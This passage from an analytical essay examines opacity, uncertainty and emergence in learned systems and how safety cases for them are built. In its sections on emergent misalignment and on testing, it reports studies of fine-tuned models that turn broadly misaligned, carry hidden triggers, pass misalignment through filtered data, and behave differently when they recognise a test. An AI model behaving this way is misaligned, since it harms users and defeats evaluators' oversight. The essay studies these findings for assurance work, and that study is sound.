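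Later research has found a plausible cause inside the models. One team used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's activations into features, and found a "toxic persona" feature that became stronger when the model learned to write insecure code and was then active on unrelated questions too. Other teams found directions in the activations that raise or lower misalignment when researchers add or subtract them. Betley and colleagues take these findings as support for the hypothesis that the same features drive many kinds of harmful behaviour. If so, training a model to write insecure code would strengthen such a feature and also affect the model's advice about medicine or marriage.

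*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that narrow fine-tuning wears away the model's earlier safety training. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of Qwen that had never had safety training, and it gave misaligned answers at a high rate after training on insecure code but not after training on secure code. This version answered everything with code, so they had to put their questions inside a programming task, and it was sometimes hard to distinguish insecure code from a misaligned answer.

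Betley and colleagues say that their questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in use. One of the later studies found that at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure to produce the effect, and that a little more training on harmless examples reduced it considerably. A few bad examples included by accident are therefore unlikely to produce the effect, at least with that kind of data.

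The persona feature makes the word "emergent" more apt for emergent misalignment than for many of the sudden abilities. If one feature accounts for insecure code, bad medical advice and praise for dictators, it provides the kind of short description that Krakauer et al. require for emergence. It is still uncertain how much of the behaviour the feature accounts for.

### What groups of models settle on

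Some properties belong to a group but not to any of its members. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a flock of birds that avoids obstacles together, although each bird only avoids crowding its neighbours, matches their direction and stays near them.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, tested whether something similar happens with language models. They ran groups of between 24 and 200 agents, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name, such as a letter of the alphabet, from a list. They gained points if they picked the same name and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, and nobody told it that it was part of a larger group.

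The groups nevertheless came to use a single name. That is not very surprising in a game that rewards matching, and simpler simulated agents do the same. The more interesting result is that, in some cases, groups settled on one name far more often than the other, even though an agent that had not yet played had no preference between them.

A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose every agent starts by choosing A or B with equal probability, so that testing the agents one at a time before they play would reveal no bias. After a match, an agent keeps its choice. After a mismatch, an agent that chose A keeps it 70% of the time, and one that chose B keeps it 50% of the time. Half of the first pairs match, and these agents remain evenly divided. Among the rest, the share choosing A in the next round is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6. Overall, 55% of the agents now choose A, so later rounds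 produce more matches on A than on B, and the lead grows.

Ashery and his co-authors also added agents that always used the same alternative name. Once there were enough of them, a number that differed between models, the rest of the group abandoned its convention and adopted theirs. The game is much simpler than the work that companies give to teams of agents, which have instructions and different roles, and usually earn no points for agreeing. The experiment shows that a collective bias is possible, but it doesn't measure how common such bias is in those teams.

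Models can also influence one another through training data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers made a copy of GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code. This model then produced sequences of numbers, and the researchers deleted any that contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A second model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned, even though a person reading them would have seen only ordinary-looking numbers.

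### From the part to the whole

A failed test on a small model is weak evidence about a larger one, and how weak depends on the scoring. If a model gets none of 100 ten-symbol answers right, its true accuracy on whole answers could still be as high as 3%, or about 70% per symbol. A modest improvement may then be enough to make the next model useful. Developers can learn more from the same small models by scoring partial answers, training several copies and fine-tuning them on the task. A good result on a small model may not hold for a larger one either, since Lourie and colleagues found tasks on which scores fell as models improved.

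Tests can miss emergent misalignment because they cover the wrong behaviour, even when they are run on the right model. Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a chatbot on old advice about skin complaints, much of it bad. Testing the chatbot on skin complaints might reveal the bad advice, but not what it would now tell a patient about money or a violent partner. Even a wide range of questions can miss the problem if they come in the wrong format. Betley and colleagues also produced models that were misaligned only when the prompt contained a trigger, such as a specific word, so thousands of questions without the trigger would not reveal the misalignment.

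Testing each member of a group more thoroughly on its own does not solve the problem. In the example with names A and B, the bias depends on how agents respond to a mismatch, so a tester would have to let them play or reproduce their memories of earlier rounds. The result may also depend on which other agents are in the group, as it did when Ashery and his co-authors added their stubborn agents. A company that replaces some of its agents with a newer model cannot assume that its earlier test of the group still applies.

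## Whether belief can be justified without seeing inside

A company that replaces some of its agents can test the new group. If the group does well often enough, people will start to believe its answers without knowing how it reaches them. Philosophers disagree about whether a good record justifies believing them this way. The record matters less when people can check an answer directly, as they can with a mathematical proof.

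### What a track record has to include

Durán and Formanek proposed computational reliabilism in 2018, in the same paper as their definition of opacity. The theory applies Goldman's view that reliable processes produce justified beliefs to computer simulations. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extended it to medicine. On their account, a doctor can be justified in believing a classifier's result if the classifier gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow the computation.

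They doubt that explanations can provide this justification. An explanation often comes from a second program, and as Theunissen and Browning also noted, the doctor then has to consider whether that program is reliable. A third program that explained the second would raise the same question. Explanation tools can still be useful, because engineers can test them, for example by training a classifier to respond to ink and checking whether the tool reports the ink. But such a test gives the tool a track record, so even people who want to look inside a system depend on reliability at some point.

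Unlike Goldman's view, computational reliabilism asks people to find evidence that a process is reliable. Durán, in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, sorts this evidence into three kinds, which might apply to the skin classifier as follows:

| Kind of evidence | What it concerns | For the skin classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical robustness | Design, code, data and maintenance | Accuracy holds up with a new camera |
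| Scientific practice | Fit with the theories and methods of the field | Laboratories confirmed the diagnoses used as labels |
| Social construction of reliability | Debate in scientific and public communities | Dermatologists have criticised the trials and accept the results |

No item in the table guarantees reliability, and how much each one counts depends on the use. Durán uses a network from 2016 to show why accuracy is not enough. The computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained it on about 1,850 identity photographs, 730 of which showed people who had been convicted of crimes or were wanted by the police. Durán treats its score of 0.954 as accuracy, but strictly the score is the probability that the network rates a random photograph from the criminal group higher than a random one from the other group. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with random labels, its accuracy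 fell to 48%, which they took as evidence against overfitting.

Durán argues that the network still justifies no belief about who is a criminal, because nothing in science supports inferring crime from faces and researchers can produce high accuracy by choosing the data and settings carefully. A reliabilist could add that Wu and Zhang only had a record of how well their network told two collections of photographs apart. Who ended up in the criminal collection depended partly on whom the police pursued, and nobody measured how often the network was right about who had committed a crime.

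Grote and colleagues doubt that computational reliabilism can work where standards are unsettled. The 2018 version relied partly on a history of successful use and on expert judgement, and so presupposed a field that agrees on how to use such systems. Judges, for instance, have no agreed rule for how much weight to give a computer's estimate that a defendant will reoffend. The theory may then presuppose what it is supposed to supply.

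This objection is weaker for the skin classifier, because pathologists had standards for diagnosing tissue long before anyone trained a network. But doctors have no comparable tradition for combining a score with their own opinion. Grote and colleagues therefore want randomised trials to test whether doctors make better decisions with a system's help, though such trials raise problems that drug trials do not.

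A record can also go out of date because people act on the predictions. If a forecast of an epidemic leads to a lockdown, the lockdown changes the epidemic. Because developers train large language models on much of the internet, testers may also struggle to find questions that a model has not already seen, or to say which uses its test results cover.

### Instruments and experts

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, accepts that scientists can be justified in trusting deep learning, but argues that none of the familiar justifications fits. One familiar justification is a record of past success. The record of deep learning in general doesn't help, because nobody knows how many failed networks researchers have discarded. A single network's record is more informative, but D'Amour and colleagues found that networks with equal test scores can behave differently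 in use. In some fields, extreme cases are so common and so varied that even a large test set misses many of them.

Scientists trust many instruments because a physical process connects the instrument to what it measures. In a Geiger counter, radiation knocks an electron loose from a gas, that electron frees others, and the device detects the resulting charge. People don't have to understand the process to trust the instrument. Seventeenth-century astronomers could not explain how their lenses magnified, but they could test when a telescope worked, and physics ensured that it would keep working under those conditions. Duede sees no such direct connection between a network and its subject. The computer's circuits only carry out the arithmetic, and the output depends on the function that training produced.

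Like a neural network, a simulation works by calculation. Nobody can check every step of a large simulation, but scientists know which equations it solves and when its approximation methods are valid. They don't know what principles a trained network applies, so they can't work out where those principles would fail.

Trust in experts depends on their reasons. A physicist who cannot follow a proof may still believe the theorem because a respected mathematician proved it and others reviewed the proof. According to Duede, this is acceptable only because somebody has examined the proof itself. Even if a network has reasons for its outputs, nobody can examine them as they can a proof. Attribution methods only estimate how the output would change if the input were different, and scientists do not normally have to work out a colleague's reasons that way.

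The contrast with instruments is sound. The skin classifier is less dependable than a thermometer because the relation between pixels and melanoma varies with the camera and the patients, while mercury expands with heat in every clinic. The network's arithmetic is not the cause, since the same photograph normally gets the same score. Because the relation varies, users have to keep checking which clinics and patients the classifier works for.

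The contrast with experts is less convincing because real experts often cannot state all their reasons. A dermatologist may recognise a melanoma at a glance and put the reasons into words afterwards. Grote and colleagues mention a continuing debate about whether people hold machines to a stricter standard than one another. They also point out that Duede calls for a new concept of reliability without developing one. He mainly suggests that scientists could justify their trust in networks by studying them through observation and experiment, as they study nature.

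### Reasons a person can state

An internalist would not accept reliability alone as justification, however well researchers had measured it. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, calls the higher standard reflective knowledge, which requires people to understand the grounds for their beliefs. An engineer can apply Pythagoras's theorem because others have proved it, but only someone who follows the steps of a proof has reflective knowledge that it is true.

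Hila accepts that nobody can do this for everything. People may rely on sources they have not checked in detail, as long as they assess how reliable those sources are. The doctor meets this condition if she has studied the classifier's trials.

Hila is more worried about what happens when everyone relies on such sources. Engineers can trust the theorem because somebody worked through the proof. If people get correct answers from language models and stop working out the reasons, fewer of them will be able to check the answers or improve on them. Dermatology also depends on people who can check, because someone has to diagnose the lesions used to test the next classifier.

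A doctor with a justified belief about the diagnosis must still decide what to do. Durán and Jongsma regard reliability as necessary but not sufficient for acting on a result. For a very frail patient, an operation might do more harm than good even if the classifier is right.

### One ticket in a thousand

In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. Many philosophers still deny that a ticket holder can know before the draw that her ticket will lose. If she could, she could know the same about each of the other tickets and conclude that no ticket will win, which is false.

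A very accurate classifier seems to raise the same problem. If it gives 1,000 answers, each with an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A doctor who believed every answer would probably have at least one false belief, and could not tell which. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* uses the lottery to argue that AlphaFold's high reliability is not enough for scientists to know the structure of a particular protein.

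The doctor may not need knowledge, because justified confidence in a probability can be enough to decide whether to operate. In the earlier example, a missed melanoma was 20 times as bad as an unnecessary operation, so she should operate even if the probability of melanoma is only 10%.

A classifier's answer can depend on the particular case, whereas every lottery ticket has the same odds of losing. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, compares some classifiers to a well-known legal example in which a bus causes a crash and one company operates 80% of the buses in the city. The 80% figure is too weak a basis for holding the company liable because it has no direct connection to the crash. Similarly, if 2% of patients have a disease, a program that always answers "healthy" is right 98% of the time, whatever the photograph shows. The skin classifier's answer does depend on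 the photograph, so the comparison with a lottery is weaker, though how much weaker depends on which features of the photograph affect the answer.

### Right by luck

Someone who looks at a stopped clock at 8:14 and reads 8:14 has a true belief but does not know the time. Vandenburgh thinks a learned system can be right in a similar way. One network learned to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Its images of infected patients came from one collection and its images of uninfected patients from another. The collections also differed in how much space was visible above the patients' shoulders, and the network used this difference. It did very well on test images from the same collections.

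Vandenburgh tests for this kind of luck using a condition that philosophers call safety. A belief is safe if it would also be true in similar situations where the person still held it. The belief about the clock is unsafe because a minute later the same person would read 8:14 and be wrong. Researchers tested the X-ray network on images that combined healthy lungs with background features from images of Covid patients. It did worse on these images, which suggests that some of its correct answers were unsafe.

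Safety does not require a system to ignore every irrelevant feature. Let *x* be 1 if a patient is ill and 0 if not, and let *y* be 1 if an irrelevant mark is present and 0 if not. A model calculates

*z* = *x* + 0.3*xy*

and reports illness when *z* is above 0.5. For an ill patient, *z* is 1 without the mark and 1.3 with it. For a healthy patient, it is always 0. An explanation tool could correctly report that the mark affects *z*, but the mark never changes the diagnosis.

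Whether a belief is safe also depends on where someone uses the system. Suppose a network recognises Covid but also labels SARS as Covid. This hardly matters in a hospital that never has SARS patients. If SARS becomes common there, even a correct belief that a patient has Covid is unsafe, because the network could easily have given the same output for a patient with SARS.

A reliabilist can account for this by measuring reliability over cases similar to the present one instead of over all cases. Grote and colleagues describe such a proposal by the philosopher Stefan Buijsman, in which the range of cases must be wide enough to show that success is not an accident. But people have to decide which cases count as similar, and comparing pixels is a poor way to do so. Moving a patient a few centimetres is medically trivial but changes most of the pixels in an X-ray.

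The doctor's colleagues could test whether the classifier is safe without looking inside it. They could draw ink around harmless moles, photograph them again and see whether the scores rise. They would first have to suspect that ink affects the scores, and a heat map could prompt that suspicion even if it is too unreliable to justify a diagnosis.

### Mistakes no expert would make

Two systems with the same error rate can make very different errors. Humphreys imagined a man, Roger, who can almost always tell whether a photograph shows a cube, but who once calls a cube a hippopotamus. Most people would then doubt his other answers. Image networks also make such mistakes, now known as strange errors. In a famous case from 2014, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could see no difference, and a network labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Strange errors also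 occur without tampering. Vandenburgh mentions a network that mistook dough for a jigsaw puzzle.

Counting errors is not enough when some do far more harm than others. Suppose a doctor makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases, all of them confusions between similar diseases, and each causes one unit of harm. A classifier makes only 10 mistakes. Eight cause one unit of harm each, but the other two are so far off that they cause 30 units each. The doctor's mistakes cause 50 units of harm in total, and the classifier's cause 68.

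Vandenburgh replies that people make strange errors as well. A driver could mistake a painted barn front for a barn, and a zoo visitor could mistake a painted mule for a zebra. These possibilities do not stop people from knowing what barns and zebras look like, because people rarely encounter such fakes. On this view, the important question about a network's strange errors is how likely they are where people use the network.

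That is a good reply to the claim that strange errors rule out knowledge. It is less helpful to a hospital that has to prepare for them, since rare errors are hard to measure. If 10,000 test cases contain no strange errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.03% (at 95% confidence), or 300 per million patients. Humphreys proposed counting a network as reliable only if its answers always fall within a set distance of the truth, but no finite test can establish that they always will.

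People can often recognise a strange error immediately, which gives some protection. Anyone who sees both the photograph and the label "hippopotamus" will object. This does not help when software acts on the label before anyone looks. It also helps less with the skin classifier, which can only output "melanoma" or "harmless", so a bizarre mistake looks the same as an ordinary one.

### A proof that anyone can check

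These worries about the process matter little if people can establish that the result is correct. OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in work released on 26 October 2026, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the logic problem of finding out whether a set of true-or-false variables can be given values that meet every condition in a list. Each condition names three possibilities, such as "A is true or B is true or C is false", and at least one of them must hold.

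With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ choices, which for 50 variables is about a quadrillion. Cleverer algorithms don't try them all, but the hypothesis was that even the best would need at least 2^(*cn*) steps on the hardest problems, for some fixed number *c* above zero. Adding a certain number of variables would then always double the time. Anthropic's refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), contradicts this in its title, where o(*n*) means that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

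Nobody could have established this from a track record. The hypothesis covered problems of every size, so an algorithm that was fast on a million examples might still have been slow on larger ones. The evidence for the hypothesis was also partly a track record, since researchers had searched for such an algorithm for many years and not found one.

Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that OpenAI's result came with a proof checked in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof spells out every step so that a computer can check it against the rules of logic. A small core program, the kernel, does the final checking, and it applies the same test whether the proof came from an opaque network or a careful mathematician. People who accept the result need to trust the kernel, but they don't need to trust whoever wrote the proof or know how the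 author found it.

A checked proof establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to make sure the statement means what they think it means. If the definitions allowed an algorithm to do unlimited work in one step, a theorem about fast algorithms would be easy to prove but worthless, and Lean would still accept it. Readers need to examine the definitions and the final statement, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

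The check also does not give anyone Hila's reflective knowledge. A reader can be certain that a fast algorithm for 3-SAT exists without understanding why it is fast. In this case, according to Fortnow, researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The theorem does not guarantee that the algorithm is useful in practice either, because a bound of this kind allows it to be very slow on problems of ordinary size.

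Few questions outside mathematics and software can be checked this way. Nobody can write a formal definition of melanoma in terms of pixels, so Lean has no statement about the photograph to verify.

### Suggestions that others test

A network can also be useful when researchers use it only to decide what to investigate. Duede treats this as discovery rather than justification, and one of his examples comes from knot theory. Mathematicians suspected a connection between a knot's geometry and its signature, a number that describes the knot algebraically. In work published in 2021, they and researchers at DeepMind trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, well above chance, so some connection probably existed.

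The researchers then measured how much each input affected the predictions, and found that three mattered far more than the rest. The mathematicians combined these three into a new quantity, the natural slope, and conjectured how it was related to the signature. They found knots that contradicted their first version, so they corrected it and proved the result, and that proof justifies the theorem regardless of where the idea came from.

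For this purpose, a network can be wrong fairly often as long as its suggestions are easy to test. Its mistakes then waste time but do not become accepted results. Testing cannot recover good ideas that the network never suggests, and it is a weaker safeguard when the tests are so slow or expensive that scientists skip them.

### Proteins without a theory

Biologists often use AlphaFold's predicted structures without testing them. They want the structures of particular proteins, which AlphaFold predicts directly, and confirming a prediction in a laboratory is slow and expensive. In drug discovery, according to *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, researchers use other software to design molecules that might fit a predicted structure, then test the best molecules without first confirming the structure. A molecule that works is indirect evidence that the structure was about right, but one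 that fails could have failed for many reasons.

The paper sets out three claims that cannot all be true if nobody can know the principles AlphaFold uses:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. Unconfirmed predictions are not scientific knowledge unless they follow from theories, laws or mechanisms that are.
3. Scientific knowledge cannot be hidden from every human.

Halley's comet illustrates the second claim. Astronomers know it will return in 2061 because they can derive the date from a theory of its motion. Biologists have no general theory of how proteins fold. The paper keeps the first two claims and gives up the third. It suggests that AlphaFold contains a principle of folding that science as an institution knows, although no person does. It draws on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that science can know things no individual knows, provided it has ways to filter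 out falsehoods and uses the results in further work.

This is a large concession, and the argument depends on AlphaFold having learned such a principle. The paper leaves open whether it did or relies on shortcuts unrelated to how proteins fold. A simpler option is to give up the second claim and accept that enough evidence of reliability can support a prediction without a theory. The paper rejects this option because such evidence shows only that the predictions are reliable. But its main argument for requiring more than reliability is the lottery example, and AlphaFold's predictions differ from lottery tickets because they depend on each protein's sequence.

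The paper also doubts that computational reliabilism can cover AlphaFold, since nobody can validate a prediction for a protein whose structure is unknown. That is true when a prediction is made, but laboratories can later determine the structures of some new proteins and see how often AlphaFold was right. In CASP, a regular contest, teams predict structures that laboratories have found but not yet published, and AlphaFold 2 was far more accurate than its rivals there in 2020. AlphaFold also gives a confidence score for each part of a structure, so users can check how often parts with similar scores were right.

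This evidence is strongest for proteins like those that laboratories have studied. It may be weak for unusual proteins, and some biologists still insist on experiments.

### A picture of something nobody had seen

No such collection of known answers existed for the first picture of a black hole's shadow, published in 2019. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to get the resolution of a single telescope as wide as the Earth. Because there are few telescopes, they collect only a small part of the information required for a complete picture, and very different pictures fit the same data. Software has to fill the gaps with assumptions, for example about how smooth the picture should be.

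In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) explain how the astronomers checked that the ring in the picture did not come from those assumptions. The astronomers made images with several methods and many settings, and trusted only the features that kept appearing. The ring kept appearing, but the positions of bright spots on it varied with the method, so the astronomers treated those positions as products of the software. For Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, they sorted the images into four groups, three of which showed a ring.

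Agreement between methods is strong evidence only if they can fail separately. Suppose three methods each show a false ring 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will show one together only 0.1% of the time. But if a flaw in the shared data produces a false ring in every method 2% of the time, adding more methods cannot bring the rate of false agreement below 2%.

The official images did not use machine learning. Researchers connected with the project later used a learning method called PRIMO to make a picture of the first black hole that was about twice as sharp. PRIMO learned what black holes look like from simulations of the hot gas around them, though it is not a deep network. Some of the simulations match the observations of that black hole well. For Sagittarius A*, the collaboration compared its simulations with 11 observed properties, and none matched them all.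 Six simulations seemed to match at first, but each failed at least one test when the astronomers ran it for longer. They could not tell whether the physics, the measurements or the numerical methods were at fault. A system trained on these simulations could therefore produce a picture of Sagittarius A* that is sharp but wrong.

| | Known answers to test against | Independent checks on the particular result |
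|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold's structures | About 170,000 structures by 2020, and new ones since | Possible in a laboratory, but rare |
| The official black-hole images | Artificial data only | Several methods applied to the same observations |
| PRIMO's sharper image | Simulations | Images made by other methods, but at lower resolution |

AlphaFold therefore has the better track record, but the black-hole ring has stronger evidence for that individual result. The finer detail in PRIMO's image has less support than the ring because the other methods cannot show it.

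Doboszewski and Elder conclude that astronomers should trust opaque methods only where other methods provide independent checks, and that with those checks, astronomers have little need for explanations of how the opaque methods work. But astronomers want machine learning because the older methods are slow. For example, an image published in 2024 used observations from 2018. Repeating every analysis with the older methods would save no time, so astronomers would have to check a sample and rely on the opaque method's track record for the rest.

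Astronomers searching the Hubble Space Telescope's archive for asteroids followed a similar plan. More than 11,000 volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails in the images, and a network trained on their work then searched the whole archive. It flagged 2,487 possible new trails, and the astronomers examined these and confirmed 1,701, or 68%. This check removed the false alarms but could not reveal the trails that the network had missed. Estimating how many it missed would require searching a random sample of the images in which it found nothing.

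## How the three problems differ and combine in a safety argument

Missing an asteroid trail in an old photograph harms nobody, so the astronomers could accept an unknown number of misses. People who want a learned system to drive a car or advise patients have to argue in advance that serious mistakes will be rare. Opacity, uncertainty and emergence weaken that argument in different ways, and solving one problem can leave the others unsolved.

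### One problem at a time

A forecasting rule can be uncertain even if anyone can read it and it has no interacting parts. Suppose a farmer forecasts a 60% chance of rain tomorrow if it rained today and a 20% chance if it did not. This rule may be perfectly calibrated. With these chances, it rains on one day in three, and a farmer who always predicts the more likely outcome is wrong on about 27% of days.

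A bank's program that adds up ten billion transactions is opaque in Humphreys's sense, because nobody could repeat the sum by hand. But the same records always give the same total, and the program does only what its author intended.

The Game of Life has two short rules and no randomness, and a patient person could check every step by hand, yet nobody could guess from the rules how the R pentomino will end up. Whether this is emergence without opacity depends on the definition of opacity. By Beisbart's standard, the pattern is fairly opaque too.

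These cases suggest that transparency is not a general solution. The farmer's rule is already public, so publishing it would not correct his forecasts, and the rules of the Game of Life are public too. Transparency would help most with the bank's program, but even there a worried customer would learn more from a second program that recalculated the total.

Looking inside a learned system can indirectly reduce the problems of uncertainty and emergence. If developers discover that a skin classifier responds to ink, they can retrain it and remove some of its errors, though not those caused by aleatoric uncertainty. They can look for an unplanned behaviour only once they have some idea of what it might be.

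Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of them US Department of Defense staff, call for a different kind of transparency in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. They want testers, operators and senior officials to be able to see how a developer justifies each claim about a system and which data support it. A developer can provide this even for a network that nobody understands.

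### Claims, evidence and argument

Such a justification usually takes the form of a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to encourage developers of the most capable general-purpose models to write safety cases.

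In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) divide a safety case into claims, evidence and argument. A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings. Evidence is an observation, measurement or experiment that supports a claim. The argument connects the claims and evidence in a hierarchy, with smaller claims supporting larger ones up to a single claim at the top.

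Imagine a group of clinics that wants an assistant, based on a large language model, to answer patients' messages without a nurse reading the replies first. It fails badly if it tells someone with an emergency to wait. The top claim is that in these clinics the assistant fails badly in fewer than one in a million conversations. The developer might support it like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence |
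|---|---|
| "Fails badly" covers the serious harms | Doctors' analysis of what could go wrong |
| The test conversations are like those patients will have | Records of how testers sampled real messages |
| The judges recognise a bad failure when they see one | A trial with deliberately planted failures |
| The assistant passed enough tests | The number of tests and their results |
| Patients get the same assistant that passed | Version records and monitoring |

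The test results give a failure rate under test conditions. The claims about sampling, judging and versions extend that rate to the clinics, and the doctors' analysis connects it to safety. This layout lets a critic challenge one row without having to dispute the rest. It also makes clear that even an excellent test result cannot support the top claim if the sampling was poor.

### Three million clean trials

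How many tests are enough? If the assistant fails badly with probability *p* in each conversation, and the conversations are independent, then

chance of no failures in *n* trials = (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

This chance is 5% when *np* is about 3. So if the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, at least 95% of such test runs would reveal a failure. Statisticians therefore take 3/*n* as the 95% upper limit after a clean run. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer needs about three million trials without a bad failure. If one occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the developer needs about 4.7 million trials in total, with no second failure.

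The trials have to be independent. A developer who takes 1,000 real messages and has software reword each one 3,000 times gets three million conversations. But if the assistant treats all versions of a message alike, the test counts as only 1,000 trials, and the upper limit is three in a thousand.

Somebody also has to judge the replies. At two minutes each, judging three million replies would take 100,000 hours, or more than 50 years of full-time work. The developer could use a second language model as the judge, but a judge that misses half of the bad failures doubles the number of trials needed, to six million.

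One in a million is not an especially strict standard either. If patients have three million conversations a year with the assistant, a failure rate just under the limit still means nearly three bad failures a year. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that rates of this order correspond to only "modest" assurance. For commercial aircraft, they put the tolerable rate of catastrophic failure at about one in a billion flying hours. Establishing that by testing alone would take about a billion hours, or around 115,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, it would take more than a century.

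### When the trials stop counting

The three million trials are evidence only about conversations like those in the test. Suppose one real conversation in 1,000 is of a kind the testers never sampled, perhaps because the clinics have begun to serve a community that writes in another language. If the assistant fails badly in 1% of those, these failures alone occur at a rate of 0.001 × 0.01, or ten in a million conversations. That is ten times the limit, and the test would not detect it.

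Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, call the difference between a system's estimated failure rate and its actual failure rate in use the "assurance gap". They study machines such as self-driving cars, whose surroundings nobody can describe completely. They sort the uncertainty in a safety argument into four levels. At the lower two, engineers can calculate with probabilities and confidence intervals, as in the 3/*n* rule. At the upper two, they have to ask whether the evidence is complete and whether they understand what gives rise to the situations in which the system works. Three million more trials from the same source would narrow the interval but would not help them answer either question.

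Language models add a further difficulty because test results are a less reliable guide to their behavior in real use when the model identifies an input as a likely test.

If the developer releases a new version every month, a year's versions need 36 million clean trials. In conventional software, engineers try to isolate the critical parts, so that a fault elsewhere cannot spread to them and those parts stay small enough to examine closely. A trained network has no such isolation. Extra training on insecure code changed GPT-4o's answers about medicines and dictators, so the clinics cannot assume that training the assistant to book appointments more politely will leave its medical advice unchanged.

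Most safety standards already require manufacturers or operators to retest and recertify a system when they change it, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). The report predicts that learned components will need more of both, because developers keep updating models and the conditions of use change. Kapusta and colleagues likewise make any declaration of safety conditional on continued checks.

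Old results can also lose their value even when nobody has changed the model. Suppose the clinics connect their assistant to a booking program that moves everyone without a phone number to the ordinary queue, where a clerk can write to them. The assistant correctly marks a man with chest pain as urgent, but he has no phone number, so the booking program correctly moves him to the ordinary queue. Both programs have passed their own tests, yet together they delay an urgent case. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a system failure, as opposed to a component failure. Their examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the automated flight controls of the Boeing 737 MAX.

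### Why inspection does not fill the gap

Aircraft are certified without 115,000 years of testing because engineers examine the design and construction as well as the finished product. Bloomfield and Rushby explain how much this helps.

Suppose that after a thorough examination engineers are 95% confident that a system contains no dangerous fault, and they then run it for *n* hours without a failure. A fault that causes frequent failures would probably have shown up by now, while one that causes rare failures may well stay hidden for some time yet. Whatever the failure rate, the chance of a failure in the next 10*n* hours is less than 4%.

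Without the examination, the same test provides much weaker evidence. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of running another *n* hours without a failure is only about 50%, and the chance of running another 10*n* hours without one is about 9%.

The engineers can then extend their confidence in stages. In the first year only a few aircraft are flying, so they may need confidence for just 100,000 hours, which requires 10,000 hours of testing. That year's flights become evidence for the next, larger fleet. The safety researcher Philip Koopman has criticised such step-by-step arguments when they rest only on tests and accumulated experience. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, and defend these arguments only where a prior examination supports them.

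For the clinics' assistant, the three problems make one another worse. The developer needs a huge number of trials because the outputs are uncertain, and the trials soon go out of date because new behaviour can emerge after an update or in a new combination. Nobody can make up the difference by examining the network, as an aircraft engineer would examine an aircraft, because the network is opaque and interpretability methods still miss much of what it computes.

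A field trial would at least solve the sampling problem, because all the test conversations would be real. Nurses could read every reply before it went out and record the bad ones. At 10,000 conversations a day, three million would take 300 days, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model.

### Trust the network or guard it

Engineers disagree about what to do next. Burton and Herd think a convincing safety case for a learned component is sometimes possible, provided its makers admit what they do not know and restrict where it operates. They trace much of the difficulty to emergence. An image is a set of pixel values, but "pedestrian" exists only as a higher-level concept, so engineers cannot completely specify pedestrians in terms of pixels. One of their remedies is to change the task so that the car must avoid every obstacle, human or not, and therefore does not need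 a perfect definition of a pedestrian.

In the clinics, this might mean that the assistant handles only bookings and a nurse gets any message about symptoms. Burton and Herd then recommend two cycles of work. Before release, developers train and test the system, analyse its failures and revise the requirements until the evidence is good enough. After release, they keep observing it. They can relax the restrictions if the observations support their assumptions, but may have to tighten them or withdraw the system if something unexpected turns up.

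Bloomfield and Rushby prefer a safety argument that hardly depends on the network. They think it is currently infeasible to understand a learned component well enough to rule out dangerous faults, and they regard proposals for AI with guaranteed safety as speculative. They would surround the component with simpler "guards", some of which engineers can verify by conventional means.

In the clinics, a guard might be a short program that sends any message containing phrases such as "chest pain" or "can't breathe" directly to a nurse. Suppose the assistant alone would fail badly in one of every 10,000 conversations, and the guard catches 99% of the messages the assistant would get wrong. Together they would fail once in a million conversations. By the 3/*n* rule, the developer could support the two figures by testing the assistant on about 30,000 conversations and the guard on about 300 messages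 the assistant would get wrong, with no failures in either test. Testing the combined system as a whole would take three million conversations without a failure.

This saving depends on the guard and the assistant failing for different reasons. Suppose a tenth of the assistant's bad failures involve messages that the guard always misses, such as those with badly misspelt symptoms. The combined failure rate would then rise to about 11 in a million. The 300 test messages must therefore be typical of the ones the assistant gets wrong, which are hard to collect if its errors are rare.

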